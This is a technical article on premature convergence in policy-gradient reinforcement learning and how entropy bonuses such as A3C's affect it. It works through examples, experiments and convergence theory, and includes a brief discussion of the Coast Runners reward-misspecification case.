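# Premature convergence and entropy regularization in deep reinforcement learning, and what carries over to language models

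## How a policy-gradient learner settles too early

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour so that rewarding actions become more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Programs trained this way play video games and control simulated robots, and developers now train language models with the same methods.

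A policy-gradient learner produces its own training data by choosing which actions to try, and it learns only about those actions. It can therefore settle on a mediocre behaviour and stop trying the alternatives before it has found out how good they are. Researchers call this premature convergence. The usual countermeasure is entropy regularization, which rewards the learner for keeping its choices random. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) set out the algorithm on which most policy-gradient methods build and already warned that it can settle on an inferior action.

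### States, policies and returns

*The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the standard definitions of the terms used here. A state is a snapshot of the environment at one moment, such as the position of every piece in a game. An action is a move available in that state. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each state, and the program chooses each action by sampling from those probabilities. A rollout is one sampled run of the policy, such as a game from start to finish.

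The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, usually with later rewards discounted. The value of a state, V, is the average return over everything the policy might do from that state. The advantage of an action is the average return after taking it, minus V. A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy's average in that state, so even a poor action can have a positive advantage if the policy's average is worse.

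Entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of action a. It is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With three actions and natural logarithms the maximum is about 1.10.

### The REINFORCE update

Policy-gradient methods change the parameters of the policy, θ, in the direction that raises expected return. The simplest of them is Williams's REINFORCE. After drawing action a and receiving reward R, the program makes the update

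θ ← θ + η (R − b) ∇ log π(a)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely. The learning rate η sets the step size. The baseline b is a reference level, often a running average of past rewards. The update raises the probability of actions that earn more than b and lowers the probability of those that earn less.

Williams proved that the average of these updates points along the gradient of expected reward for any baseline b that does not depend on the action just drawn. The baseline drops out of the average because probabilities sum to one, so a constant reward for every action gives an average update of zero. For longer rollouts, the return replaces R, and the program sums the log-probability terms over all steps. Williams found this version especially slow because it credits every step equally. Later methods replace the return with estimates of each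 action's advantage.

When there is a finite list of actions, the network usually gives each one a score, or logit, θ(a), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(b)

No probability is ever exactly zero, and only differences between logits matter. Raising one logit lowers the probability of every other action.

The exact gradient is easy to find in a problem that lasts a single step, which the literature calls a bandit. Let r(a) be the average reward of action a, so that V = Σ π(b) r(b). Changing the logit of a changes the probability of a itself at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)), and the probability of any other action b at the rate −π(a)π(b). Multiplying each change by its reward and adding up gives π(a)r(a) − π(a)V, that is,

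∂V/∂θ(a) = π(a)(r(a) − V)

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) start their analysis from this expression in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. The bracket is the advantage. The factor in front of it causes the trouble because it makes an action's logit move in proportion to how often the policy already takes that action. In problems with many steps, the update is also scaled by how often the policy visits the state, so the logit of a rarely taken good action moves even more slowly in a rarely visited state.

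### Three actions and an exact gradient

Suppose action A gives a reward of 0.8, B gives 1.0 and C gives 0, and the policy already chooses A with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.01. Its average reward is V = 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.77.

| Action | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Logit gradient | Probability after one update (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.95 | +0.03 | +0.0285 | 0.9524 |
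| B | 1.0 | 0.01 | +0.23 | +0.0023 | 0.0098 |
| C | 0 | 0.04 | −0.77 | −0.0308 | 0.0378 |

B, the best action, has by far the largest advantage, and its logit rises. But A's logit rises twelve times as fast, and because the probabilities depend only on differences between logits, B's probability falls at first. This happens even though the update follows the exact gradient of expected reward, with no noise or estimation error.

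B loses probability at first because C lowers the average reward V to 0.77, below A's reward of 0.8. A is therefore better than average, and the fastest way to improve is to move probability from C to A. As C's probability shrinks, V rises above 0.8, A's advantage turns negative, and B can recover. Mei and colleagues showed that, with three actions, the best action's probability can no longer fall once its ratio to the worst action's probability reaches (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂)), where the rewards are ranked from best to worst. Here the threshold is 2, and the ratio starts at 0.25. With a learning rate of one, B's probability falls to roughly 0.4% over the first 370 or so updates, and B overtakes A only after about 1,500.

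Mei and colleagues give a more extreme example, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 came close to the optimum within 100 updates. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the policy came to choose the second-best action almost every time and kept doing so for more than 7,000 updates. With exact gradients, the policy eventually converges to the optimum in both this example and the one above, and Mei and colleagues proved that it always does in one-step problems. They also proved that the best action's probability never falls if all actions start out equally likely, so a temporary drop happens only when the policy initially favors worse actions.

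The guarantee is weaker for problems with many steps, because it holds only if training has some chance of starting in every state. Mei and colleagues constructed a problem in which gradient ascent can converge to a suboptimal policy if training never starts in one of the states. A program that always begins a game at the same opening screen does not meet this condition.

### What sampling adds

A real learner has to estimate the gradient from actions sampled from its own policy. In the example, it samples B 1% of the time, so a batch of 100 samples contains no B 37% of the time. With the baseline at V, sampling B raises its logit by about 0.23, while the small changes to B's logit from all the other samples nearly cancel. Almost all of B's average gradient of 0.0023 therefore comes from the one sample in a hundred that is B. A batch without B does not reinforce it, and once B's probability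 has fallen to 0.4%, about two-thirds of batches of this size contain no B.

Sampling can also make a policy favor a worse action even when it starts out uniform. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied a continuous-time approximation of softmax policy gradient on a problem with two good actions, one slightly better than the other, and many very bad ones. The bad actions quickly lose probability to the two good ones, but one good action, determined at random, gains much more than the other. By the time the bad actions have negligible probability, that action has nearly all of it, and it may be the slightly worse one.

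How small the learning rate must be to prevent this depends on the gap between the two. With only two actions, a rate just below the gap suffices. With more actions, Lattimore proved that the rate may have to be on the order of the gap squared, and that otherwise the loss relative to always playing the best action can grow in proportion to the length of training. For a gap of 0.01, ignoring constants, that means a rate near 0.0001, compared with nearly 0.01 for two actions. A second paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), extends the guarantee for small enough rates to ordinary discrete updates. However, the bound on lost reward grows as the learning rate shrinks.

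The answer to whether a learner can stay stuck forever has changed since 1992. That year, Williams pointed to an old two-action scheme, a special case of REINFORCE, which adjusts the action probability directly instead of adjusting a logit. On average it always moves towards the better action, but it has a nonzero chance of settling permanently on the worse one, much as a random walk with a favourable drift can still hit the wrong barrier. He conjectured that REINFORCE algorithms in general share this flaw, but that the probability of such a failure is "typically comfortably small".

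For the softmax policy in one-step problems, the conjecture is too pessimistic. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, showed that action probabilities fall no faster than about 1/t after t tries. The softmax slows their fall because a draw of A raises A's logit by an amount proportional to 1 − π(A), which vanishes as A becomes certain. The sum of 1/t grows without limit, so the program keeps trying every action. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee of reaching the best action to any constant learning rate, assuming that no two actions have the same average reward.

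"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. Suppose a learner without a baseline has a learning rate of one and has so far drawn only A, receiving a reward of 0.8 each time. If there are two other actions, equally likely at the start, their combined probability shrinks roughly as 1/(1.2t), where t is the number of tries. Between the thousandth and ten-thousandth tries, the expected number of draws of either action is therefore only about two. On a fixed computing budget, this is hard to distinguish from being stuck.

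Faster update rules lose even the guarantee. Natural policy gradient, a popular variant, rescales the step so that a nearly deterministic policy can still change quickly. It beats the plain method when the gradient is exact. But *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that with sampling, the policy can draw one inferior action so many times in a row that it never draws the others again. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) observed this with two actions, whose rewards were 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. Out of 100 runs of 200 steps each, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the action with reward 0 as the learning rate increased.

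The baseline doesn't change the average update, but it can affect whether the learner settles too early. With a baseline of −1, even a reward of zero counts as better than expected, so the program becomes more likely to repeat whatever it does. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes the program less likely to repeat what it has just tried. Chung and colleagues tested two baselines that produce the same amount of noise in the updates, one above and one below the level that minimizes that noise, on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some runs with the lower baseline, and some at the noise-minimizing level, ended on the second best. This is a problem for the usual view that a baseline is there to reduce noise. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards would be ideal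 (0.9 in the example with A, B and C, where each draw of A would then make A less likely), but choosing it requires knowledge of the rewards that the learner is still trying to acquire.

The same pattern appears when the task takes many steps. Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, trained REINFORCE to move a point around a square containing a nearby goal with a reward of 1 and a distant goal with a reward of 10, with a small penalty for every step. They tried 800 random learning rates for each setup. Rates below the best one were mostly slow but safe. Above it, success fell sharply: entropy dropped within a few updates, and return then stayed mediocre for a long time. The failed runs stopped finding anything new rather than diverging, which is what one might expect from steps that are too large. Some neural-network policies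 failed even at small learning rates, and the experimenters had no firm explanation for this.

### What premature convergence is not

Low entropy alone does not show that a learner settled too early. Lehmann notes that every finite problem has a deterministic optimal policy, so a successful learner should usually end up with little randomness. In the three-action example, the entropy is 0.22, and it would be the same if B had the 95% and A the 1%. Jordan and colleagues also saw entropy fall fast in some of their successful runs, when the policy happened to head for the distant goal early on. They could tell these runs from the failures because they had placed the larger reward themselves. When nobody knows the best achievable score, a flat learning curve with low entropy could mean that the learner succeeded or that it settled too early. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside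 the run, such as another run that scored higher.

A learner can also fail because it never reaches a reward. If every rollout returns zero and the baseline is also zero, R − b is zero and the policy stays as random as it began. This happens when random actions are too unlikely to reach the reward, as in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. It differs from premature convergence because the policy has not settled on any behavior.

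The two failures can look alike on a plot of returns. Chung and colleagues built a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. With their lowest baseline, the agent earned nothing, just as it would have if it had wandered without finding a goal. But its entropy had collapsed. The low baseline had reinforced moves that earned nothing, so the agent had committed to a route that reached no goal within the time limit. Distinguishing this from unlucky wandering requires plotting entropy alongside returns.

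An agent can also seem to have settled too early when it has in fact learned the optimal policy for its reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) made the boat-racing game Coast Runners the standard example. The intended goal was to finish the race quickly, but the agent received points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same ones. DeepMind (2020) attributed this to the extra points, which had changed the optimal policy so that circling was the right answer to the problem as posed. More exploration would only help an agent find the loop sooner. Scoring the intended behaviour under the actual reward can distinguish the two cases. If it scores higher than the agent's behaviour, the agent stopped exploring too early, and if it scores lower, the reward is at fault.

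### Where the exploration comes from

Q-learning, the main alternative to policy-gradient methods, runs this risk in a different form. It estimates the return of each action and chooses actions based on those estimates. It usually explores with an epsilon-greedy rule, which picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. With ε at 0.1 and three actions, the program tries B on average at least once in thirty draws throughout training, however good A looks. If the estimates are plain averages of past rewards and the rewards are free of noise, a single draw of B raises its estimate above A's, and the program switches to B without having to shift probability gradually from one to the other.

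Direct policy optimization explores through the randomness of the policy it is optimizing, rather than through a separate setting, as Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*. Each successful update therefore reduces the exploration needed to find a better policy. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* explains that the policy typically grows less random over training because the update favours rewards it has already found, and that this may trap the policy in a local optimum.

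Chung and colleagues proved that even natural policy gradient reaches the best action in a one-step problem if it draws its actions from a second policy and corrects the updates for the difference between the two policies. The second policy must keep a minimum probability on every action, which may shrink over time, but more slowly than 1/√t. The correction divides by the probability of the action drawn and has a reputation for instability in longer tasks. Deep policy-gradient methods have mostly kept sampling from the policy being trained and added a reward for entropy. This reward keeps the policy from becoming deterministic, even when, as Chung and colleagues point out, the optimal policy is deterministic.

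## A3C and the entropy bonus on Atari games

Researchers began rewarding policies for entropy long before deep reinforcement learning. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tried several variants of REINFORCE on search problems. One variant, REINFORCE/MENT, also maximized entropy and did especially well on what they called "more hierarchically organized tasks".

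These tasks had no states and no sequences of moves. The program proposed a string of zeros and ones, received the value of a fixed function at that string as its reward, and tried again. The functions came from Ackley (1987), *A Connectionist Machine for Genetic Hillclimbing*. Ackley's test problems included functions he devised and graph partitioning, the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups while cutting as few links as possible. Williams later explained that the entropy variant did especially well where some hierarchical organization helped the search. In graph partitioning, for instance, it may help to place whole clusters of nodes before single nodes.

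*Parallel Recombinative Reinforcement Learning* (Likas, Blekas and Stafylopatis, 1996) describes how plain REINFORCE gets stuck on such problems. Each bit has an adjustable weight that sets the probability that the bit is one. As the probabilities approach zero or one, the program proposes the same string over and over. The running average of past rewards then approaches that string's reward, the difference between them goes to zero, and learning stops. As a remedy, Williams and Peng had proposed in 1989 shrinking every weight slightly at each update, which pulls every probability back towards one half.

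### How A3C works

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) brought the entropy term into deep reinforcement learning with an algorithm called A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of each state. In the Atari experiments, a single network produced both. Its early layers processed the screen image, and two separate outputs gave the action probabilities and the value V.

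Sixteen threads on one computer each played their own copy of the game and trained this one network together. Each thread repeated the following cycle:

1. It copied the current parameters of the shared network.
2. It played up to five actions, sampling each from the policy, and stopped sooner if the game ended.
3. It estimated the advantage of each action it had taken.
4. It computed the resulting changes to the policy and the value estimate, and applied them to the shared parameters without waiting for the other threads.

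For an action at time t, with k steps left until the end of the five-step stretch, the advantage estimate is

r(t) + γ r(t+1) + … + γᵏ⁻¹ r(t+k−1) + γᵏ V(s(t+k)) − V(s(t))

where γ is the discount factor, 0.99 on Atari. The estimate adds up the rewards that the thread actually received, uses V to stand in for everything after them, and subtracts the value of the starting state. The first action of a stretch therefore gets credit for five real rewards and the last for only one.

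Writing R for everything in that expression except the final −V(s(t)), the policy moves in the direction

∇ log π(a) (R − V) + τ ∇H

The first term is the REINFORCE update with V as the baseline. The second is the entropy bonus, weighted by τ, which Mnih and colleagues write as β. Neither R nor V includes entropy, so an action gets no credit for leading to states where the policy can remain random. Soft actor-critic later added this credit. The A3C paper's pseudocode omits the entropy term.

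The parallel threads also help with exploration because they are likely to be in different parts of the game at any moment. But they all sample from nearly the same policy, so if it becomes almost deterministic, all sixteen will respond to a given screen in the same way.

### Settings and results

Mnih and colleagues set the entropy weight τ to 0.01 for every Atari game and for TORCS, a driving simulator in which the agent was rewarded for speed along the track. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the entropy is at most log 18, or 2.89, and the bonus is less than 0.03 per state.

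For robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, "Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning" used an entropy coefficient of 0.0001. Actions there are continuous, and the network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian (normal) distribution from which the program draws its action. The entropy of a Gaussian with variance σ² is ½(log(2πσ²) + 1) per dimension. It depends only on the distribution's width, so the bonus spreads actions more widely around the mean without moving the mean. This entropy also has no upper limit. The Atari and MuJoCo coefficients therefore weight different quantities, and the smaller one does not necessarily mean a weaker push towards randomness.

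A3C set a new record for the average score on 57 Atari games. Scores were scaled so that random play was 0% and a human tester was 100%. A version with a memory component averaged 623% after four days on 16 processor cores, while the best earlier method averaged 464% after eight days on a graphics processor. A few games with very high scores can dominate such an average, and A3C's median score was somewhat lower than the earlier method's, at 113% against 128%. In TORCS, A3C reached roughly 75% to 90% of a human tester's score in about 12 hours.

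None of these results isolates the effect of the entropy bonus. Mnih and colleagues state that it "improved exploration by discouraging premature convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies", but they report no comparison with τ set to zero. They did vary the number of threads, the optimizer and the learning rate. In five games they trained A3C with 50 different learning rates and starting points, and almost no run with a good learning rate ended with a score of zero. They took this as evidence that the method doesn't collapse once it is learning. But all of these runs used the bonus, and a policy that has settled too early can score well above zero, as in the three-action example, where always choosing A earns 0.8.

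The earlier evidence for the entropy bonus is also narrower than it sounds. "Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports that Williams and Peng found the technique particularly helpful on "tasks requiring hierarchical behavior", which suggests tasks with many steps, such as games. But their 1991 program chose a single string and received a single reward.

### The gradient of entropy

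What the bonus does to a particular action follows from the definition of entropy. The derivative of −π log π with respect to π is −(log π + 1). Multiplying this by the rate at which each probability changes with the logit of a, as in the reward gradient, and adding over all actions gives

∂H/∂θ(a) = −π(a)(log π(a) + H)

This has the same form as the reward gradient, π(a)(r(a) − V). The quantity −log π(a) takes the place of the reward. It is large when an action is rare, and its average over the policy is H, just as the average reward is V. The two gradients add up to

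π(a) [ r(a) − V + τ(−log π(a) − H) ]

so the bonus acts like an extra reward for choosing actions that the policy rarely chooses.

The entropy gradient still contains the factor π(a), however, so the logits of rare actions again move slowly. As an action's probability falls towards zero, −log π(a) grows only logarithmically, so its product with π(a) shrinks. With two actions, the gradient reduces to −π(1 − π)w, where w is the difference between their logits, and it fades as the policy approaches certainty. The weight decay of 1989 is proportional to w alone, so it is strongest when the policy is most certain.

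A3C's entropy bonus and the 1991 version have the same average effect in a one-step problem, but A3C's has an advantage when the program learns from samples. A3C computes ∇H from the full list of action probabilities in each visited state, so it can raise the logit of an action that no thread has tried. In the 1991 version, as Williams describes it, the entropy term was part of the reward signal, so it affected learning only through the strings the program sampled.

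### The three-action example with a bonus

In the earlier example, actions A, B and C give rewards of 0.8, 1.0 and 0, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04. The gradients for each logit are:

| Action | From reward | From entropy | Total, τ = 0.01 | Total, τ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.0285 | −0.1636 | +0.0269 | +0.0089 |
| B | +0.0023 | +0.0438 | +0.0027 | +0.0076 |
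| C | −0.0308 | +0.1198 | −0.0296 | −0.0164 |

The entropy term lowers A's logit and raises the other two. It raises C's almost three times as fast as B's, because C is more probable and the bonus doesn't depend on reward.

An action's probability rises when its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all the logits. Under the reward gradient alone, B's logit falls behind this average by 0.0236 per update. The entropy gradient, before multiplication by τ, moves it ahead by 0.194. The two effects cancel when τ is 0.0236/0.194, or about 0.12, so B's probability rises from the start only if τ is larger.

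With the entropy weight of 0.01 that A3C used on Atari, B's probability still shrinks by 2.1% in the first update, compared with 2.3% without the bonus. But these small effects accumulate. With exact gradients and a learning rate of one, B's probability falls to a minimum of about 0.5% instead of 0.4%, and B overtakes A after roughly 950 updates instead of 1,500.

A larger coefficient avoids the initial drop but changes the final policy. The learner now maximizes V + τH, and the best policy for that objective gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/τ). At τ = 0.12, that policy chooses B about 84% of the time, A 16% and C almost never. Its average reward is 0.97, whereas always choosing B would earn 1. At τ = 0.01, the lost reward is negligible. At τ = 1, the policy chooses B only 46% of the time and its average reward is 0.76, slightly less than the 0.77 it earned before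 training.

### Choosing the coefficient

The formula exp(r(a)/τ) shows that whether a coefficient is large or small depends on the differences between rewards. If the rewards of two actions differ by Δ, the best policy under the bonus chooses the better one exp(Δ/τ) times as often. With τ at 0.01 and a difference of 0.01, the ratio is 2.7, and the policy keeps trying both. With a difference of 0.2, as between B and A, the ratio is almost 500 million. In a long game, Δ is the difference between the returns that follow the two actions, which may be much larger than any single reward.

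Multiplying all rewards by ten therefore has the same effect on the best policy as dividing τ by ten. If the example's rewards were 8, 10 and 0, B's probability would rise from the start only if τ were above 1.2. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) makes the general point that the size of the rewards sets the balance between reward and entropy, and that ordinary reinforcement learning is the limit as rewards become infinitely large.

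This matters on Atari, where one version of A3C scored about 6 points in Pong and over 900,000 in Atlantis. Learners for these games commonly clip each reward to between −1 and 1, which makes it more reasonable to use one entropy coefficient for every game. But even with clipping, the difference in expected return between good and bad actions varies from game to game and from state to state.

A direct test of the coefficient comes from Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans (2016), in *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards*. They trained REINFORCE with and without an entropy term on six small programming tasks, such as copying a hidden sequence of characters, writing it backwards, or adding two numbers. In five of the tasks, each correct character earned 1 point, and a wrong one cost half a point and ended the attempt. The sixth, BinarySearch, rewarded finding a number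 in a sorted list in few steps. For each coefficient they ran every task 60 times, with 12 combinations of learning rate and gradient limit and five random starts for each. These are the percentages of runs that solved the task:

| Task | τ = 0 | τ = 0.005 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 85.0 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 3.3 |
| DuplicatedInput | 68.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 0.0 |
| RepeatCopy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
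| Reverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| ReversedAddition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| BinarySearch | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

The benefit of a small bonus is modest. On Copy, it raised the success rate from 85% to 90%, which is only three more runs out of 60 and could easily be chance. RepeatCopy, where the program writes a sequence forwards, backwards and forwards again, gives better evidence, with seven successes at τ = 0.01 and none without the bonus. The harm from a large bonus is much clearer, since Copy fell from 54 successes with the small bonus to two at τ = 0.1. But Reverse did best at τ = 0.1, so even tasks with the same scoring rules did not share a best coefficient.

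Nachum and colleagues attribute the weakness of entropy regularization on long tasks to its undirected exploration. The bonus encourages random actions at every step, and one wrong action can take the program off the optimal path. A program that makes a random mistake on 1% of steps will spoil about 28% of its attempts at a 33-step task. Their alternative gives extra weight to action sequences whose reward is high relative to the probability the policy assigns them. It solved DuplicatedInput in all 60 runs and ReversedAddition in 30% of them, but it solved Copy in only 75%, a lower share than plain REINFORCE.

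Starting with a large coefficient and lowering it during training also avoids the conflict. In the three-action example, a coefficient of 0.2 makes B's probability rise from the first update, but the best policy at that setting gives B only 73%. Lowering the coefficient to 0.05 afterwards raises this to 98%. *Learning Minimally Rigid Graphs with High Realization Counts* (2026) uses such a schedule to search for extremely rare graphs, a problem much closer to the 1991 problems than to Atari. The search needs randomness early on to avoid settling on inferior structures, but a policy that stays too random cannot reliably build good graphs.

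Mnih and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero during training in many of their Atari runs, but this does not have the same effect as lowering τ. A smaller learning rate shrinks the reward and entropy terms equally, so the policy moves more slowly towards the same compromise between them. Lowering τ removes the compromise, but the timing has to be guessed. If τ falls before the learner has tried B often enough, B's probability can start shrinking again, and a learner that has rarely drawn B has little data to show that τ fell too soon.

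## What an entropy bonus changes in a gridworld with exact gradients

Ahmed and colleagues tested a decaying entropy coefficient on a 5 × 5 grid, which was small enough to compute the policy gradient exactly. The agent started in the top left corner and could move up, down, left or right. Going right led to a corner with a mediocre reward, and going down led to a corner with the best one. The policy was a softmax with separate logits for every square. The program used the known rules of the grid to sum over all possible moves instead of sampling rollouts, so its gradient contained no noise.

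About 25% of random starting policies still ended at the mediocre corner, but none did when Ahmed and colleagues added entropy to the reward and lowered its coefficient during training. Because the entropy was in the reward, an action's return also included the policy's entropy in later squares, unlike in A3C.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that entropy regularization can help only by reducing noise in the gradient or by changing the objective that the learner maximizes. The gradient in the gridworld is exact, so the improvement there must come from the changed objective. Researchers often blame the failures of policy gradients on noisy gradient estimates and credit entropy with making the learner try more actions, but neither explanation applies here because the program has a full model of the grid.

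However, this function and its exact gradient depend on where the policy goes. Suppose the policy goes right 97% of the time in every square and takes each of the other actions 1% of the time. Four downward moves in a row would reach the best corner, but this policy makes them only once in 100 million attempts, so the best reward contributes almost nothing to the gradient. If every action had a probability of at least 10%, this would happen at least once in 10,000 attempts. A more random policy therefore gives that distant reward more influence on the gradient, even when there is nothing left to discover.

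### The objective around the mediocre solution

Ahmed and colleagues used two tests to examine the shape of the objective, O, which is the expected return as a function of the policy's parameters θ. In the perturbation test, they took a small step of size α from a solution in a random direction d, took the opposite step, and recorded both changes in the objective:

Δ⁺ = O(θ + αd) − O(θ)

Δ⁻ = O(θ − αd) − O(θ)

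If the objective is roughly quadratic nearby, Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ equals 2α times the slope along d, and Δ⁺ + Δ⁻ equals α² times the curvature. Repeating this in many directions shows the shape of the objective around the solution. If both changes are negative in every direction tested, the solution is probably a local maximum. If both are close to zero in every direction, the region is flat.

At the mediocre solution, the objective had negligible slope and slightly negative curvature, and none of the sampled directions improved it. Gradient ascent takes steps proportional to the slope, so a learner there hardly moves. When Ahmed and colleagues added entropy to the objective, or made the policy more random, many directions improved the objective.

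The interpolation test evaluates the objective further away, along the straight line between the parameters of the mediocre solution and those of the best one. Without entropy, a sharp valley separated the two. A valley is plausible here because changing a single move does not help. An agent that steps down once and then goes right along the second row misses the mediocre corner and gets no closer to the best corner. With entropy added and some uniformly random moves mixed into the policy, the objective became smooth along this line, and for some settings it rose steadily to a region with a high return.

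Two solutions may be connected by a curved path even if the straight line between them crosses a valley. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with a simple function whose maxima form a continuous curve, although the function dips along a straight line between two of them. The perturbation test avoids this problem but covers only a small neighbourhood. Together, the tests and the 25% failure rate are good evidence that entropy removed a real obstacle in this grid.

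### Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah

The same researchers then trained the simulated MuJoCo robots Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. They could no longer compute exact gradients, so they used REINFORCE with large batches of 128 rollouts to limit noise in the gradient estimates. The policy drew each action from a Gaussian distribution, whose entropy they controlled by setting the standard deviation σ by hand and keeping it fixed during training. They then scored the learned policy with the randomness switched off. The experiment therefore tests the effect of randomness itself, not whether an entropy bonus would keep a policy that random when the reward favours a narrower distribution.

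In Hopper and Walker, policies with σ above 0.1 learned faster than those with σ = 0.1, and their final average reward was two to eight times as high. The best learning rate was ten times as large at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.1. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to curvature, which fluctuated strongly during training when σ was small. A constant learning rate has to be small enough for the most sharply curved part of the optimization path, so a smoother objective allows larger steps throughout training.

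They also examined a poor Hopper solution on which training had stalled. Without randomness, the objective curved downwards in 84% of the sampled directions, as it would near a local maximum. At σ = 1, almost all of the curvature was too small to distinguish from sampling noise, and the objective rose all the way along the straight line to a better solution. The same happened for some, but not all, of the other pairs of solutions in Hopper and Walker.

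HalfCheetah did not follow this pattern. More random policies learned somewhat faster at first, but the random seed mattered more, and every value of σ led to a similar final reward. Curvature barely changed with σ, and the researchers found no pair of solutions that became connected when the policy was more random. This is a problem for the view that low-entropy policies fail because they explore too little, since in HalfCheetah they did as well as the others. The benefit of smoothing evidently also depends on the task. The learning curves average only five random seeds, and Ahmed and colleagues caution that the curves support only the broad trend. The researchers could not identify which features of a task make its objective difficult.

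Smoothing also has a drawback. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) shows that a random policy makes the objective easier to climb but moves it further from the original problem. The paper relates policy gradients to the backward heat equation, which reconstructs an earlier temperature pattern from one that diffusion has evened out, and is very sensitive to small errors. Similarly, a learner with access only to the smoothed objective may have trouble recovering fine details of the original, including a narrow peak that holds the best policy.

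### Convergence rates

The theory of Mei and colleagues supports the view that entropy can help even without sampling noise. In one-step problems with rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that softmax policy gradient without entropy satisfies

V* − V ≤ 5 / (c²t)

after t updates with a learning rate of 2/5. Here V* is the best possible average reward, and c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point during training. If all K actions start out equally likely, c is at least 1/K. After a bad start, it can be tiny. In the earlier three-action example it is about 0.004, and the bound promises an average reward within 0.01 of the best only after some 30 million updates. The learner actually gets there in about 4,000, so the bound is very cautious.

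Mei and colleagues also proved that, with learning rates up to one, the shortfall δ = V* − V eventually cannot fall faster than in proportion to 1/t, so the bound's dependence on t cannot be improved. This is because the gradient shrinks as the policy improves. An update raises the objective by roughly the square of the gradient, and near the optimum the gradient is at most proportional to δ. Each update therefore removes an amount proportional to δ², and each successive halving of a small shortfall takes twice as many updates as the one before.

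With entropy in the objective, the gradient is at least proportional to the square root of δ, where δ is now the shortfall in reward plus entropy. Each update removes a fixed fraction of what remains, so the shortfall shrinks exponentially. Optimization researchers call this linear convergence because the number of correct digits grows linearly with the number of updates. For a learning rate η, the proven shortfall is at most a constant times

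exp(−2τηc′(t − 1))

where c′ is the lowest probability that *any* action has during training, including the worst.

This makes the guarantee much weaker than "exponential" suggests. Suppose the rewards are again 0.8, 1.0 and 0, and τ is 0.01, A3C's setting on Atari. The best policy under the regularized objective gives the worst action a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Since c′ cannot be larger than this, the formula guarantees no noticeable progress in any feasible time. Training may go much faster in practice, but the theorem does not show this. The two rates also describe convergence to different policies, because the regularized learner approaches a policy that remains partly random.

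For problems with many steps, Mei and colleagues proved the same two rates assuming that training can start in any state. Ahmed and colleagues' gridworld violates this assumption because the agent always starts in the same corner, so the 25% of runs that failed do not contradict the theorem.

Meeting the condition does not make training fast, either. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems with at most three actions per state in which softmax policy gradient without entropy is extremely slow. Training starts in every state with equal probability, the initial policy is uniform, and the gradient is exact. The number of updates needed to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 is still at least on the order of

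(1/η) |S|^(2^(k/(1 − γ)))

where |S| is the number of states, γ is the discount factor and k is a positive constant.

The delay comes from a chain of states in which the right choice in one state depends on what the policy does in others. The number of updates required at each main state is at least on the order of the number required two states earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, a delay of 1,000 updates grows to about 32,000 two states along the chain, then to 5.6 million, then to more than 10 billion. Starting from a uniform policy prevents such delays in one-step problems, but not here. Li and colleagues suggest that regularization or a different update rule may be necessary. Natural policy gradient avoids this slowdown, but it is guaranteed to reach the optimum only with exact gradients.

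### Removing the bias

A fixed entropy coefficient leaves the policy short of the optimum however long training lasts. Ding, Zhang and Lavaei (2021), in *Beyond Exact Gradients*, give a bound for the version of entropy regularization that also counts future entropy. The best regularized policy loses at most

τ log|A| / (1 − γ)

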